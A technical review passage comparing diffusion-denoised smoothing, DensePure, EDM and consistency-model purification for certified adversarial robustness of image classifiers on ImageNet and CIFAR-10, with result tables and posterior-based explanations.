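Forgetting the factor of two when choosing the timestep lowers accuracy but leaves the certificates valid. At σ = 0.25, matching the timestep to σ instead of 2σ gives ᾱ ≈ 0.94, which corresponds to noise half as strong as the noise actually in the image, so the model will probably leave much of it there. Confusing the scales when reporting the radius is worse. Carlini and colleagues compute radii on the larger scale and then halve them, and skipping the halving would give radii twice as large as the theorem guarantees. Their results pass a simple check for this error. If their σ = 0.25 had referred to images scaled from −1 to 1, it would be 0.125 on the usual scale, and 10,000 samples could not certify any image beyond a radius of 0.40, yet they certify most images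 at 0.5.

Adding the noise before stretching the pixel range gives the same result. DensePure's certification script, *eval_certified_densepure.py*, takes a noisy image on the scale from 0 to 1 and then maps each value v to 2(v − 0.5).

### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used a 552-million-parameter diffusion model that Dhariwal and Nichol published in 2021. The model is unconditional, so it receives no information about what the picture shows. The classifier was BEiT large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters that labels 88.6% of clean validation images correctly. They certified 1,000 randomly chosen test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. They did no training of their own.

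| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.50 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.00 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

*Certified accuracy of DDS on ImageNet in percent, from Carlini and colleagues. Zeros mark radii beyond the ceiling set by 10,000 samples.*

The first column shows how the noise affects accuracy without an adversary. BEiT loses about 6 points at σ = 0.25, about 12 at σ = 0.5 and nearly 29 at σ = 1.0. σ = 0.5 looks like the best compromise. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is only 3.3 points below that of σ = 0.25, and it still certifies 54.3% of images at radius 1.0, where σ = 0.25 certifies none.

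Comparisons with other methods again use the best noise level at each radius, so no single smoothed classifier achieves all the figures reported for DDS, or all those reported for a competing method.

Several of those competitors train the classifier to cope with noise. MACER trains it directly for larger certified radii. In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) average the outputs of three noise-trained ResNet-50s, so that the networks' random errors tend to cancel out. DRT also uses an ensemble and trains its members together.

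| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier trained for noise** | | | | | |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49.0 | 37.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| MACER | 57.0 | 43.0 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Horváth and colleagues | 57.0 | 44.6 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 21.2 |
| DRT | 46.8 | 44.4 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| **Denoiser and ordinary classifier** | | | | | |
| Salman and colleagues | 33.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 | not listed | not listed |
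| Lee | 41.0 | 24.0 | 11.0 | not listed | not listed |
| DDS | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent by L2 radius, as compiled by Carlini and colleagues.*

DDS leads the best earlier methods by 14 points at radius 0.5 and by almost 10 at radius 1.0. Test samples of this size leave an uncertainty of a point or two in each figure, so both leads are far too large to be sampling error. The lead over earlier denoisers is larger, at 30 points over Lee at radius 0.5, but DDS also uses a different classifier there, BEiT, which is much larger and more accurate than Lee's ResNet-50.

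Carlini and colleagues claim to beat every earlier certified defence on ImageNet up to radius 2.0, but in their own table DRT is ahead by 1.7 points at radius 1.5 and by 0.9 at 2.0, and the ensembles of Horváth and colleagues are marginally ahead at 1.5. These margins are within sampling error, so it is fair to call both radii a tie. The paper describes DDS as 7 points behind the state of the art at radius 3.0, but in the table it is 10.3 points behind DRT. It also trails MACER there, and beats only the original noise-trained network among the four shown.

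### The deficit at large radii

DDS loses at radius 3.0 because its votes are less consistent, even though it classifies more images correctly. At σ = 1.0 its standard accuracy is 60.0%, against 49.8% for DRT and 38.6% for the best ensemble of Horváth and colleagues at that radius. At radius 3.0, DDS certifies 22% of the images it classifies correctly, compared with 47% for DRT and 55% for the ensemble.

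With σ = 1.0, a certificate at that radius requires the base classifier to return the right label on at least 99.87% of noisy copies. Methods that train the classifier for smoothing can encourage this consistency directly by penalizing networks whose answers change from one noisy copy to the next, but they lose some standard accuracy. Neither BEiT nor the diffusion model was trained for this consistency.

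Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model misleads the classifier. Given an extremely noisy picture, it may "hallucinate" features of another class. At small radii, the vote can tolerate an occasional hallucination, but at radius 3.0 even one in 500 copies is too many.

Some of the gap may also come from the number of samples. Horváth and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image, ten times as many as Carlini and colleagues. To certify an image at radius 3.0, at most three of 10,000 copies may be mislabeled, but about 100 of 100,000 may be, which is a threefold higher error rate. An image that the base classifier mislabels on one copy in 2,000 has a low enough error rate to be certified at radius 3.0, but 10,000 copies will contain about five errors on average, so certification will usually fail. With 100,000 copies it would almost always succeed. More samples would raise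 the 13.1%, though published figures do not show by how much.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the DDS experiment with the same diffusion model and classifier on 500 ImageNet images, also with 10,000 copies of each. They obtained higher figures throughout, which is another reason to be cautious about the exact numbers.

| DDS on ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 1,000 images | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
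| Xiao and colleagues, 500 images | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |

*Certified accuracy in percent by L2 radius.*

In the second set of figures, DDS is clearly ahead of DRT at radius 1.5, level with it at 2.0 and about four points behind at 3.0. The choice of test images can explain a three-point difference between the runs, but probably not the nine-point difference at radius 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the repeat result was lower rather than higher, at 56.2% for radius 0.5 compared with the 63.0% Carlini and colleagues reported. Some detail of the set-up presumably differed. On ImageNet, DDS has a large lead at small radii in both runs, but the ranking at radius 1.5 and above depends on which run is used.

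### The contribution of extra data

Unlike most of its competitors, BEiT was trained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger collection of photographs, before training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The noise-trained ResNets were trained only on the standard training set, so some of the 14-point lead might come from the additional photographs rather than the diffusion model.

Carlini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using Nichol and Dhariwal's 50-million-parameter diffusion model, trained only on CIFAR-10. Their main classifier was an 87-million-parameter vision transformer (ViT), pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10, where it reaches 97.9% accuracy on clean images. For the comparison, they replaced it with a 36-million-parameter Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, which reaches 95.2%. They certified the whole test set using 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

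| Method | Extra data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS with Wide-ResNet | no | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| DDS with ViT | yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Denoiser of Salman and colleagues | no | 56.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 19.0 |
| Best earlier noise-trained result | no | 71.0 | 60.4 | 52.4 | 39.8 |
| SmoothAdv | yes | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |

*Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent by L2 radius, from Carlini and colleagues. The fourth row takes the best method at each radius. SmoothAdv trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial perturbations.*

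At radius 0.5, DDS with the Wide-ResNet certifies 55.7% of images, nearly 15 points more than the earlier denoiser of Salman and colleagues. The pretrained transformer adds another 7 points. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore requires no data beyond CIFAR-10, although part of that two-thirds may come from the Wide-ResNet being a better classifier than the older ResNet-110.

On CIFAR-10, extra data makes more of a difference when DDS is compared with classifiers trained for noise. Without extra data, DDS roughly ties with the best earlier method at radius 0.25 and is almost 5 points behind at 0.5. With it, the fair comparison is with SmoothAdv, which also had extra data. DDS leads by about 2 points at radius 0.25, trails by 0.4 at 0.5 and is well behind from 0.75 onwards. Combining two ready-made models therefore matches purpose-built training at small radii, but does not beat it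 by nearly as much as on ImageNet.

The transformer is also larger and has a different architecture, so the 7-point gap between the two classifiers is not purely an effect of data. Its lead in standard accuracy is under 3 points on clean images, but after noise and denoising it grows to 4 points at σ = 0.25, 11 at σ = 0.5 and 16 at σ = 1.0. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the transformer copes better with the slightly unnatural images the denoiser produces. A classifier can also learn this tolerance without new photographs. After fine-tuning on denoised CIFAR-10 images, the Wide-ResNet reaches 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, level with the pretrained transformer.

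The original paper has no such comparison for ImageNet, but Xiao and colleagues tried DDS with a Wide-ResNet-50-2 trained only on the standard training set. This classifier reaches 81.5% accuracy on clean images. At σ = 0.25, DDS certified 67% of images at radius 0.25 with this classifier, compared with 76% with BEiT. At radius 0.75, it certified 48% with the Wide-ResNet. Salman and colleagues report 62% and 45% for a noise-trained ResNet-50 at the same two radii.

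On this evidence, DDS without extra data still beats ordinary noise training on ImageNet by perhaps 3 to 5 points. But DDS with BEiT has a standard accuracy of 77% in this comparison, whereas Xiao and colleagues report 82% in their main results, so differences of a few points may mean nothing. The Wide-ResNet is also larger than the ResNet-50. Still, the figures suggest that a good part of the 14-point lead at radius 0.5 is due more to BEiT and the photographs it was trained on than to the diffusion model.

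This weakens DDS as evidence that diffusion models are exceptional denoisers, but it matters less to someone who wants a certified classifier. Noise training has to be repeated for each new classifier, whereas DDS can use a stronger classifier as soon as it is released and benefit from the data it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues present reusing other people's training in this way as the method's main attraction.

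### Training on many noise levels

The part of the gain that isn't due to extra data must come from the denoiser or the classifier. A diffusion model called once at a single noise level does the same job as the denoisers of Salman and colleagues, so Carlini and colleagues asked why it should do better. They trained seven new diffusion models on CIFAR-10, varying only the noise in the training images, and measured how often the pretrained transformer correctly classified images that each model had denoised in one step.

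| Noise during training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the level used in the test | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 together | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
| Everything from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| Full diffusion range, far beyond 1.0 | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

*Accuracy in percent on single denoised copies, without voting or certificates, from Carlini and colleagues. The first row combines three models, one for each level.*

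The model trained on the full range of noise beats each specialist at the specialist's own noise level, by 6.5 points at σ = 0.25, 12 at σ = 0.5 and 9 at σ = 1.0. Specialists also do very poorly at other noise levels. The one trained at σ = 0.25 drops from 79.0% to 16.2% when the test noise doubles. Extending the training noise beyond σ = 1.0 helps a little at the two weaker levels and lowers the score by about a point at the strongest.

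Lee had seen the same pattern with score networks, where one network trained on many noise levels gave better certificates than separate networks trained on one level each. Lee attributes this to heavy noise scattering the training images into regions where data would otherwise be scarce, so that the network is trained there too. Neither experiment tests that explanation directly.

The specialist denoisers in this comparison were trained only to predict the noise, which amounts to using a squared-error loss. The best CIFAR-10 denoisers of Salman and colleagues were also trained through the classifier, which raised their certified accuracy, so the diffusion model's advantage over them would probably be smaller than 12 points. But the diffusion model needs no classifier or surrogate during training, and a defender who wants to smooth at σ = 0.4 instead of 0.5 only has to look up another timestep.

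## One denoising step or many

DDS calls the diffusion model once for each noisy copy. To generate images, people call the same kind of model hundreds of times, removing a little noise at each step, which gives much sharper results. A single call returns roughly the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, while the gradual process picks one of those images at random. The better procedure for certification is the one whose outputs the frozen classifier labels correctly more often.

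### An average or a random draw

Let y be the noisy image and s the standard deviation of its noise, both on the diffusion model's scale. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a clean image x given y is

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2s²) )

where p(x) is the density of clean images in general. This is the posterior distribution. It favours images that are both typical photographs and close to y.

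Multi-step reverse diffusion moves from one timestep to the previous one by subtracting part of the noise it has estimated, rescaling, and adding a little fresh noise:

xₜ₋₁ = ( xₜ − βₜ ẑ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) ) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · z′

Here ẑ is the model's estimate of the noise in xₜ, and z′ is new Gaussian noise. Xiao and colleagues prove in *DensePure* that the ideal form of this process returns a random sample from the posterior above. Their theorem assumes infinitely small steps and an exact score. It also requires that the density of clean images be twice continuously differentiable, that the images have a finite average squared norm, and that the process meet routine smoothness conditions. A companion theorem, which also assumes infinitely small steps, shows that an imperfect model's output distribution gets closer to the true posterior as its training error shrinks.

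For a single call, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DiffSmooth*, make the same assumptions about the density. They bound the distance between the one-step output and the posterior mean by a constant times the model's training loss at that noisy image. The loss is a squared error, so their argument really supports a bound on the squared distance. Even that bound is loose, because a perfect model would still have some loss: several clean images fit the same noisy one, and no model can know which was the original. Writing m(y) for the posterior mean, the expected squared error splits exactly into two parts:

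E[ ‖D(y) − x‖² | y ] = ‖D(y) − m(y)‖² + E[ ‖x − m(y)‖² | y ]

Training can reduce only the first part, which is zero when the denoiser D returns the posterior mean.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that a clean "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and that the noise has standard deviation 1. This distribution is not smooth, so it only illustrates the theorems. If the noisy value is 0.2, Bayes' rule gives +1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%. The posterior mean is

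0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × (−1) ≈ 0.20

or tanh(0.2) = 0.197 more exactly. A classifier that reads only the sign of this number will answer +1 every time, which is the best guess available. A random draw is +1 only 60% of the time, so the same classifier will answer −1 on the other 40% of draws.

The difference also affects certificates. Suppose the true value is +1 and smoothing adds fresh noise to it many times. The posterior mean has the right sign whenever the noisy value is positive, which happens on about 84% of copies. With random draws, the share falls to about 78%. At σ = 1, the radius formula gives radii of 1.00 and 0.76 for these shares, and 1.00 is the full distance from the true value to the boundary at zero. A majority vote over many draws from each noisy copy would recover the lost radius but require many more calls.

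A random draw from the posterior also has exactly twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean, a general result that Blau and Michaeli (2017) prove in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*. This is because, given y, the draw and the true image are independent samples from the same distribution, so their difference has twice the variance of either one. At a noisy value of 0.2, the expected squared error is 1.92 for the draw and 0.96 for the mean.

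The average is not always the better choice, though. Blau and Michaeli also consider a third clean value, 0. Suppose 0 occurs 10% of the time, and −1 and +1 occur 45% each. If the noisy value is exactly 0, the posterior mean is also 0, but the probability that the clean value was 0 is only about 15%. A classifier that picks the value nearest the mean would choose the least likely answer, while a random draw from the posterior would match the truth more often, about 38% of the time. Averages of photographs can go wrong in the same way, because a blend of two plausible images may resemble neither.

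### Invented detail

Carlini and colleagues compare one-step and multi-step denoising on photographs at a noise level of σ = 1.0. One-step denoising gives blurry pictures that are mostly faithful to the originals. Multi-step denoising gives sharp, realistic pictures, but some of the detail wasn't in the originals. Sometimes the picture shows a different kind of object, and the classifier confidently gives it the wrong label.

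"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" gives two reasons why the classifiers are less accurate on multi-step images. At the first call, the denoiser has all the information that the noisy image contains about the original, and each later step adds fresh noise that can only destroy some of it. The multi-step process also has to decide how to fill in the missing detail, which leaves part of the classification to the denoiser.

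Xiao and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet fell as the number of denoising steps rose when they classified a single reverse-diffusion sample for each noisy copy. They suspect that the extra randomness makes the denoised image more likely to belong to another class, as in the example with two values.

### Many steps without fresh noise

Reverse diffusion does not have to add noise. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, describe a deterministic sampler, usually called EDM, which follows the equation

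dx/ds = ( x − D(x, s) ) / s

from the starting noise level s down to zero. At every point, the path heads towards the model's current estimate of the clean image. A single step all the way to zero lands exactly on D(x, s), so one-step denoising is the crudest version of this process. Smaller steps let the model revise its estimate on the way.

In the two-value example, the estimate at noise level s is tanh(x/s²). Start from 0.2 at s = 1 and take three steps:

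| Noise level s | Current value x | Estimate of the clean value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.197 |
| 0.50 | 0.199 | 0.661 |
| 0.25 | 0.430 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1.000 | |

*Deterministic denoising of the value 0.2, computed from the equation above.*

The first step hardly changes the value, but with half the noise, 0.199 is stronger evidence for +1 than the starting value was. Further steps gradually turn a weak preference for +1 into near certainty. They add no information about the clean value, and a classifier that uses only the sign would give the same answer at the start and at the end.

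Real classifiers are less tolerant of in-between inputs. Carlini and colleagues tested EDM on CIFAR-10 with the 18-step settings that Karras and colleagues recommend. Every step except the last calls the model a second time to correct its direction, which makes 35 calls in total.

| Classifier | Denoising | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One step | 81.3 | 64.0 | 35.8 |
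| Wide-ResNet | EDM | 85.0 | 73.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT | One step | 84.9 | 71.6 | 50.8 |
| ViT | EDM | 86.1 | 73.1 | 54.0 |

*Accuracy in percent on denoised CIFAR-10 images, from Carlini and colleagues.*

EDM does better in every comparison, by 18 points for the Wide-ResNet at σ = 1.0. This rules out the number of steps as the cause of the problem. The most likely cause is the fresh noise, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* argues that errors accumulate over the steps, but with a deterministic sampler, the benefit of multiple steps outweighed any such errors.

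The information argument also ignores how easily a classifier can use the information. EDM works from the same noisy image as the one-step method and cannot add information to it, yet the classifiers do better with EDM. The table fits this explanation. At σ = 1.0, the ViT leads the Wide-ResNet by 15 points on one-step images, but the lead almost disappears with EDM. Much of the ViT's advantage therefore seems to be a tolerance for blur, which matters less when the denoiser returns sharp images.

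It is less certain whether this holds on ImageNet. Karras and colleagues found that, with their own training method, any added noise worsened generated CIFAR-10 images, but some added noise improved generated images for a 64-by-64-pixel version of ImageNet. They suggest that more varied datasets still benefit from randomness because fresh noise lets later steps correct earlier mistakes. However, they measured how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones, not whether each image keeps the content of a particular original. For purification without certificates, *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that accuracy on unattacked images drops more as the sampler becomes more random, and drops least with a deterministic sampler.

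*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from pure noise and steers each reverse step towards the input image. The noise added at each step partly hides the input, so the method can count that noise towards a guarantee based on differential privacy. In DDS, by contrast, the certificate depends only on the noise added before denoising, and noise added later just makes the votes less consistent.

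### The range of training noise

Gradual denoising calls the model at every noise level below the starting one, so it needs a model trained on a wide range of noise. One-step denoising uses only one level, and in theory the posterior mean at that level does not depend on the others. Yet standard diffusion training beat single-level training at one-step denoising, so training on the wider range must help the network learn that posterior mean.

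Carlini and colleagues trained one of their seven models on noise from 0 to 0.25. At σ = 0.25 it reached 84.5%, compared with 79.0% for the model trained only at that level and 85.5% for the model trained on the full range. This suggests that training on weaker noise accounts for nearly all of the full-range model's gain at σ = 0.25. But the model trained on 0 to 0.25 scored only 14.5% at σ = 0.5, so training on weaker noise did not prepare it for stronger noise.

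These figures, like those for EDM, are average accuracies on noisy images, not certificates. An average of 54% could mean that the classifier is right on 54% of the noisy copies of every image, in which case no certified radius at σ = 1.0 could exceed about 0.10. It could also mean that the classifier is always right on 54% of images and always wrong on the rest, in which case more than half of the images would have large radii.

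### Sharp images in one step

In *Consistency Purification*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to get the sharpness of the deterministic process from a single call, and they computed certificates. They used a consistency model, a network trained to jump from any point on a deterministic denoising path to the path's end. In the two-value example, it would turn 0.2 into +1 in one call, whereas an ordinary diffusion model returns 0.197.

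A consistency model learns to produce realistic images, but they may not have the same content as the original. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned theirs to reduce LPIPS, which uses a neural network's internal features to measure how different two images look. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images using a ViT classifier and 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

| Denoiser | Calls per copy | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
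|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS | one | 87.6 | 73.6 | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| EDM network, one step | one | 87.4 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
| EDM network, deterministic steps | several | 89.6 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| Consistency model | one | 90.4 | 77.2 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | one | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |

*Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent by L2 radius, from Li and colleagues. Each figure is the best over three noise levels.*

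With the same network, taking several deterministic steps instead of one adds 1 to 2 points at each positive radius. The ViT's gain in the earlier accuracy test was similarly small and consistent. The consistency model does about as well as the multi-step method with only one call.

At radius 0.5, the fine-tuned system beats DDS by 6.8 points, but only part of this gain comes from sharper images. Replacing the diffusion model with the EDM network, still used for one step, accounts for 3.2 points. The consistency model adds 1.0 and fine-tuning another 2.6. Each point represents only five test images, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

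Fine-tuning on squared error left certified accuracy at radius 0.5 unchanged at 59.8% and made the outputs look less like real photographs. This is expected in theory, because the output that minimizes squared error is the posterior mean, which is blurry. Fine-tuning on LPIPS instead made the outputs more realistic and more useful to the classifier. Fine-tuning on only the three smoothing levels also worked better than fine-tuning on all levels between 0 and 1 (62.4% against 59.8%), the reverse of the result for training from scratch.

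The fine-tuned consistency model also narrows the gap between classifiers. With it, a Wide-ResNet reaches 59.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 2.6 points below the ViT. The gap was about 7 points in the original DDS results. The two studies used different test images and sample sizes, but the narrower gap is consistent with the EDM experiment's finding that sharper images help most when the classifier performs poorly on blurry ones.

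Evidence beyond CIFAR-10 is limited. On 100 ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, Li and colleagues raised standard accuracy from 53% to 69%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 15% to 21%. They had no consistency model for full-size ImageNet and lacked the resources to train one. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) uses the same idea without the intermediate image. It trains one model to produce matching internal representations for noisy and clean points on the same diffusion path, and the model then predicts the label in one step.

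Sharpness makes a deterministic denoiser more sensitive to its input. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2023) proves that as the denoiser's outputs become more realistic and more consistent with its inputs, the largest change in output that a small change in input can cause must grow without limit. In the two-value example, the posterior mean passes smoothly through zero, while the sharp denoiser jumps from −1 to +1 there. Smoothing averages over such jumps by adding noise and taking a vote, but a sharp denoiser used without these steps lacks this protection.

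## Repeated sampling, voting and local smoothing

Random reverse diffusion gives the classifier a sharp image, but the image sometimes shows the wrong object. DensePure (Xiao et al.) generates many such images from each noisy copy, classifies them all, and keeps the most common label. DiffSmooth (Zhang et al.) denoises each noisy copy only once, then makes many versions of the result by adding small amounts of fresh noise, and classifies each one. Both certify more images than DDS, with the largest gains on ImageNet at radii of 1.0 and above.

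### DensePure's inner vote

For each noisy copy of the input, DensePure works as follows:

1. Look up the timestep that matches the noise level and rescale the copy, as in DDS.
2. Run random reverse diffusion from that timestep down to a clean image, in b = 10 steps.
3. Repeat step 2 from the same noisy copy, with fresh random numbers each time, until there are K = 40 clean images.
4. Classify all 40 images with the frozen classifier and return the most common label.

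The label that wins the vote among a noisy copy's 40 denoised images becomes that copy's single vote. The usual certification procedure then draws 10,000 noisy copies on ImageNet, or 100,000 on CIFAR-10, and counts their votes. Each noisy copy needs 400 calls to the diffusion model instead of one.

The full reverse process would visit every timestep between the matching one and zero, often hundreds of them. Xiao and colleagues instead keep 10 evenly spaced timesteps and enlarge βₜ, the amount of noise assigned to each step, to cover the whole jump. With b = 1, the process reduces to the one-step denoising of DDS, which involves no randomness, so all 40 images would be identical and voting would not change the result.

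In the two-value example, a single random draw from a noisy value of 0.2 returns the more likely answer, +1, only 60% of the time. A vote of 40 draws returns +1 with an outright majority about 87% of the time and ties another 6%. Averaged over all noisy values, voting raises the share of correct answers from 78% to just under 84%, about the same as one-step denoising.

In that example, the vote at best matches the one-step method. It can do better when the average of the plausible images resembles none of them. In the variant with a third clean value, 0, that occurs 10% of the time, a noisy value of 0.2 has a posterior mean of about 0.17. A classifier that picks the nearest clean value therefore outputs 0, which has a probability of only 15%. The most likely value is +1, at 51%, and a vote over enough random draws will return it. More generally, as K grows, the inner vote converges to the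 label that the classifier gives to the largest share of the plausible clean images.

### Why a random base classifier can be certified

DensePure's base classifier can give different labels to the same noisy image on two runs. The certificate still holds because Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers "any deterministic or random function".

Let h(y) be the probability that the base classifier returns label A on the noisy image y, taken over its own internal randomness. For an ordinary classifier, h(y) is always 0 or 1. For DensePure it can be anything in between. In both cases the probability that a noisy copy of x votes for A is the average of h over the Gaussian cloud around x. The Neyman–Pearson argument behind the certificate compares such averages for two overlapping clouds, and Cohen and colleagues prove it with h as a probability from the start. They also cite a later result that covers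 this case directly. If ĥ(x) is the average of any function h with values between 0 and 1, then

| Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) | ≤ ‖δ‖/σ

for every change δ. Setting ĥ(x) = pA gives the familiar radius σ Φ⁻¹(pA), whether or not the classifier is random.

This argument holds only if h is the same function at x and at x + δ, so the base classifier may use the noisy copy and its own random numbers but not the original input. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* steers its denoising towards the original input, so it needs a separate proof based on differential privacy.

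The votes must also be independent. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) explicitly requires that the base classifier's output not depend on earlier inputs or outputs. In DensePure, the 40 labels from one noisy copy are not independent, because they share the same smoothing noise. With 10,000 noisy copies there are 400,000 labels but only 10,000 votes. Using all 400,000 labels as votes in the confidence bound would raise the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25 from 0.80 to about 1.04 without justification. The results of Xiao and colleagues show no sign of this mistake, since they certify no images at radius 1.0 when σ = 0.25.

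The certificate applies only to the system that produced the votes. A defender who certifies with 40 draws and then deploys with five to save money is running a different smoothed classifier.

### The robust region of an idealised purifier

Xiao and colleagues motivate the vote with a theorem about a simpler system whose purifier is deterministic. Given an input y, the purifier returns the clean image with the highest posterior density. The theorem describes the set of inputs for which this image has the right label.

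Let x₀ be a clean image with the right label and x′ one with a wrong label. Taking logarithms of the two posterior densities shows that x₀ beats x′ exactly when

(y − x₀) · (x′ − x₀) < s² log( p(x₀)/p(x′) ) + ‖x′ − x₀‖²/2

where p is the density of clean images and s is the noise level assumed by the purifier, on the diffusion model's scale. The condition defines a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. On the straight line from x₀ to x′, the boundary lies at a distance of

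d/2 + (s²/d) log( p(x₀)/p(x′) )

from x₀, where d is the distance between the two images. If they are equally common, the boundary is halfway between them. If x₀ is more common, the boundary moves towards x′. With clean values of +1 and −1 and s = 1, making +1 three times as common as −1 moves the boundary from 0 to about −0.55.

Imposing the condition for every wrongly labelled x′ leaves a convex region around x₀. The purifier gives the right label if y falls in the region of any correctly labelled image, not only the region of the image y came from. It may therefore turn an attacked photograph of a dog into a photograph of a different dog and still give the right label. The full robust region is the union of these convex regions, and Xiao and colleagues argue that it could be much larger than the ball covered by a conventional certificate.

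The reported radii come from vote counts and the formula of Cohen and colleagues, not from this theorem. Using the theorem would require knowing the density of every natural image, and even then, finding the largest ball inside a union of convex sets is generally intractable. The theorem also concerns the single densest image, whereas DensePure takes a vote over random draws, whose majority label may differ from the densest image's label. The theorem does offer an intuition for why purification might work.

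### DensePure's results

DensePure can be compared directly with the DDS rerun described earlier, because Xiao and colleagues used the same test images and models for both.

| L2 radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0 (+2.0) | 80.2 (+3.0) | 67.8 (+3.2) |
| 0.5 | 77.8 (+3.8) | 75.6 (+3.8) | 61.4 (+3.6) |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 67.0 (+7.2) | 55.6 (+6.4) |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | 54.6 (+7.6) | 50.0 (+9.4) |
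| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.2 (+11.2) |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.8 (+6.8) |

*Certified accuracy of DensePure on ImageNet in percent, from Xiao and colleagues, with the gain over their rerun of DDS in parentheses.*

DensePure's best certified accuracies at radii 0.5 and 2.0 are 77.8% and 42.2%, compared with 74.0% and 31.0% for DDS. At σ = 1.0, standard accuracy rises by only 3 points, but certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rises by 11. The inner vote mostly makes the base classifier more consistent on images it already gets right, and DDS lacked this consistency at large radii. DensePure is clearly ahead of DRT, the noise-trained ensemble, at radius 2.0 (42.2% against 30.4%) and slightly ahead at 3.0 (25.8% against 23.4%).

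Averaged over the best result at each of the five positive radii, DensePure leads the rerun of DDS by about 7 points. Its average lead over the figures that Carlini and colleagues published would be about 12 points. As noted earlier, the choice of test images probably does not explain the whole difference between the two sets of DDS results, and both papers used 10,000 noisy copies per image. The 7-point lead is the safer estimate because it comes from testing both systems on the same images.

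On CIFAR-10 the discrepancy runs the other way:

| System | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, as published | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| DDS, rerun | 73.8 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| DensePure | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |

*Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent by L2 radius. The first row is from Carlini and colleagues, on the full test set, and the others are from Xiao and colleagues, on 500 images.*

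At radius 0.25, DensePure beats the rerun by 2.8 points and ties with the published figure. At radius 0.5, it beats the rerun by 8.4 points but the published figure by only 1.6. The gains at radii 0.75 and 1.0 are better supported because they are at least 5 points in both comparisons. At those two radii, DensePure is still a point or two behind the best classifiers trained to handle noise.

### How many draws and how many steps

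Certified accuracy rises with the number of draws K and has nearly levelled off at 40, the value Xiao and colleagues chose. Increasing the number of steps b also raises certified accuracy when the draws are put to a vote, although it lowers it for single draws. This is probably because extra steps make the images sharper but also more variable, and the vote removes much of the variability while keeping the benefit of sharpness.

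The type of classifier also affects the gain. In a test at σ = 0.25, Xiao and colleagues replaced the transformers with Wide-ResNets trained only on the standard training sets. DensePure raised their certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 48% to 61% on ImageNet and from 37% to 50% on CIFAR-10. With BEiT on ImageNet, the gain at radius 0.5 was only 5 points, from 71% to 76%. This fits the earlier finding that convolutional networks classify blurry one-step images poorly and benefit most from sharper ones.

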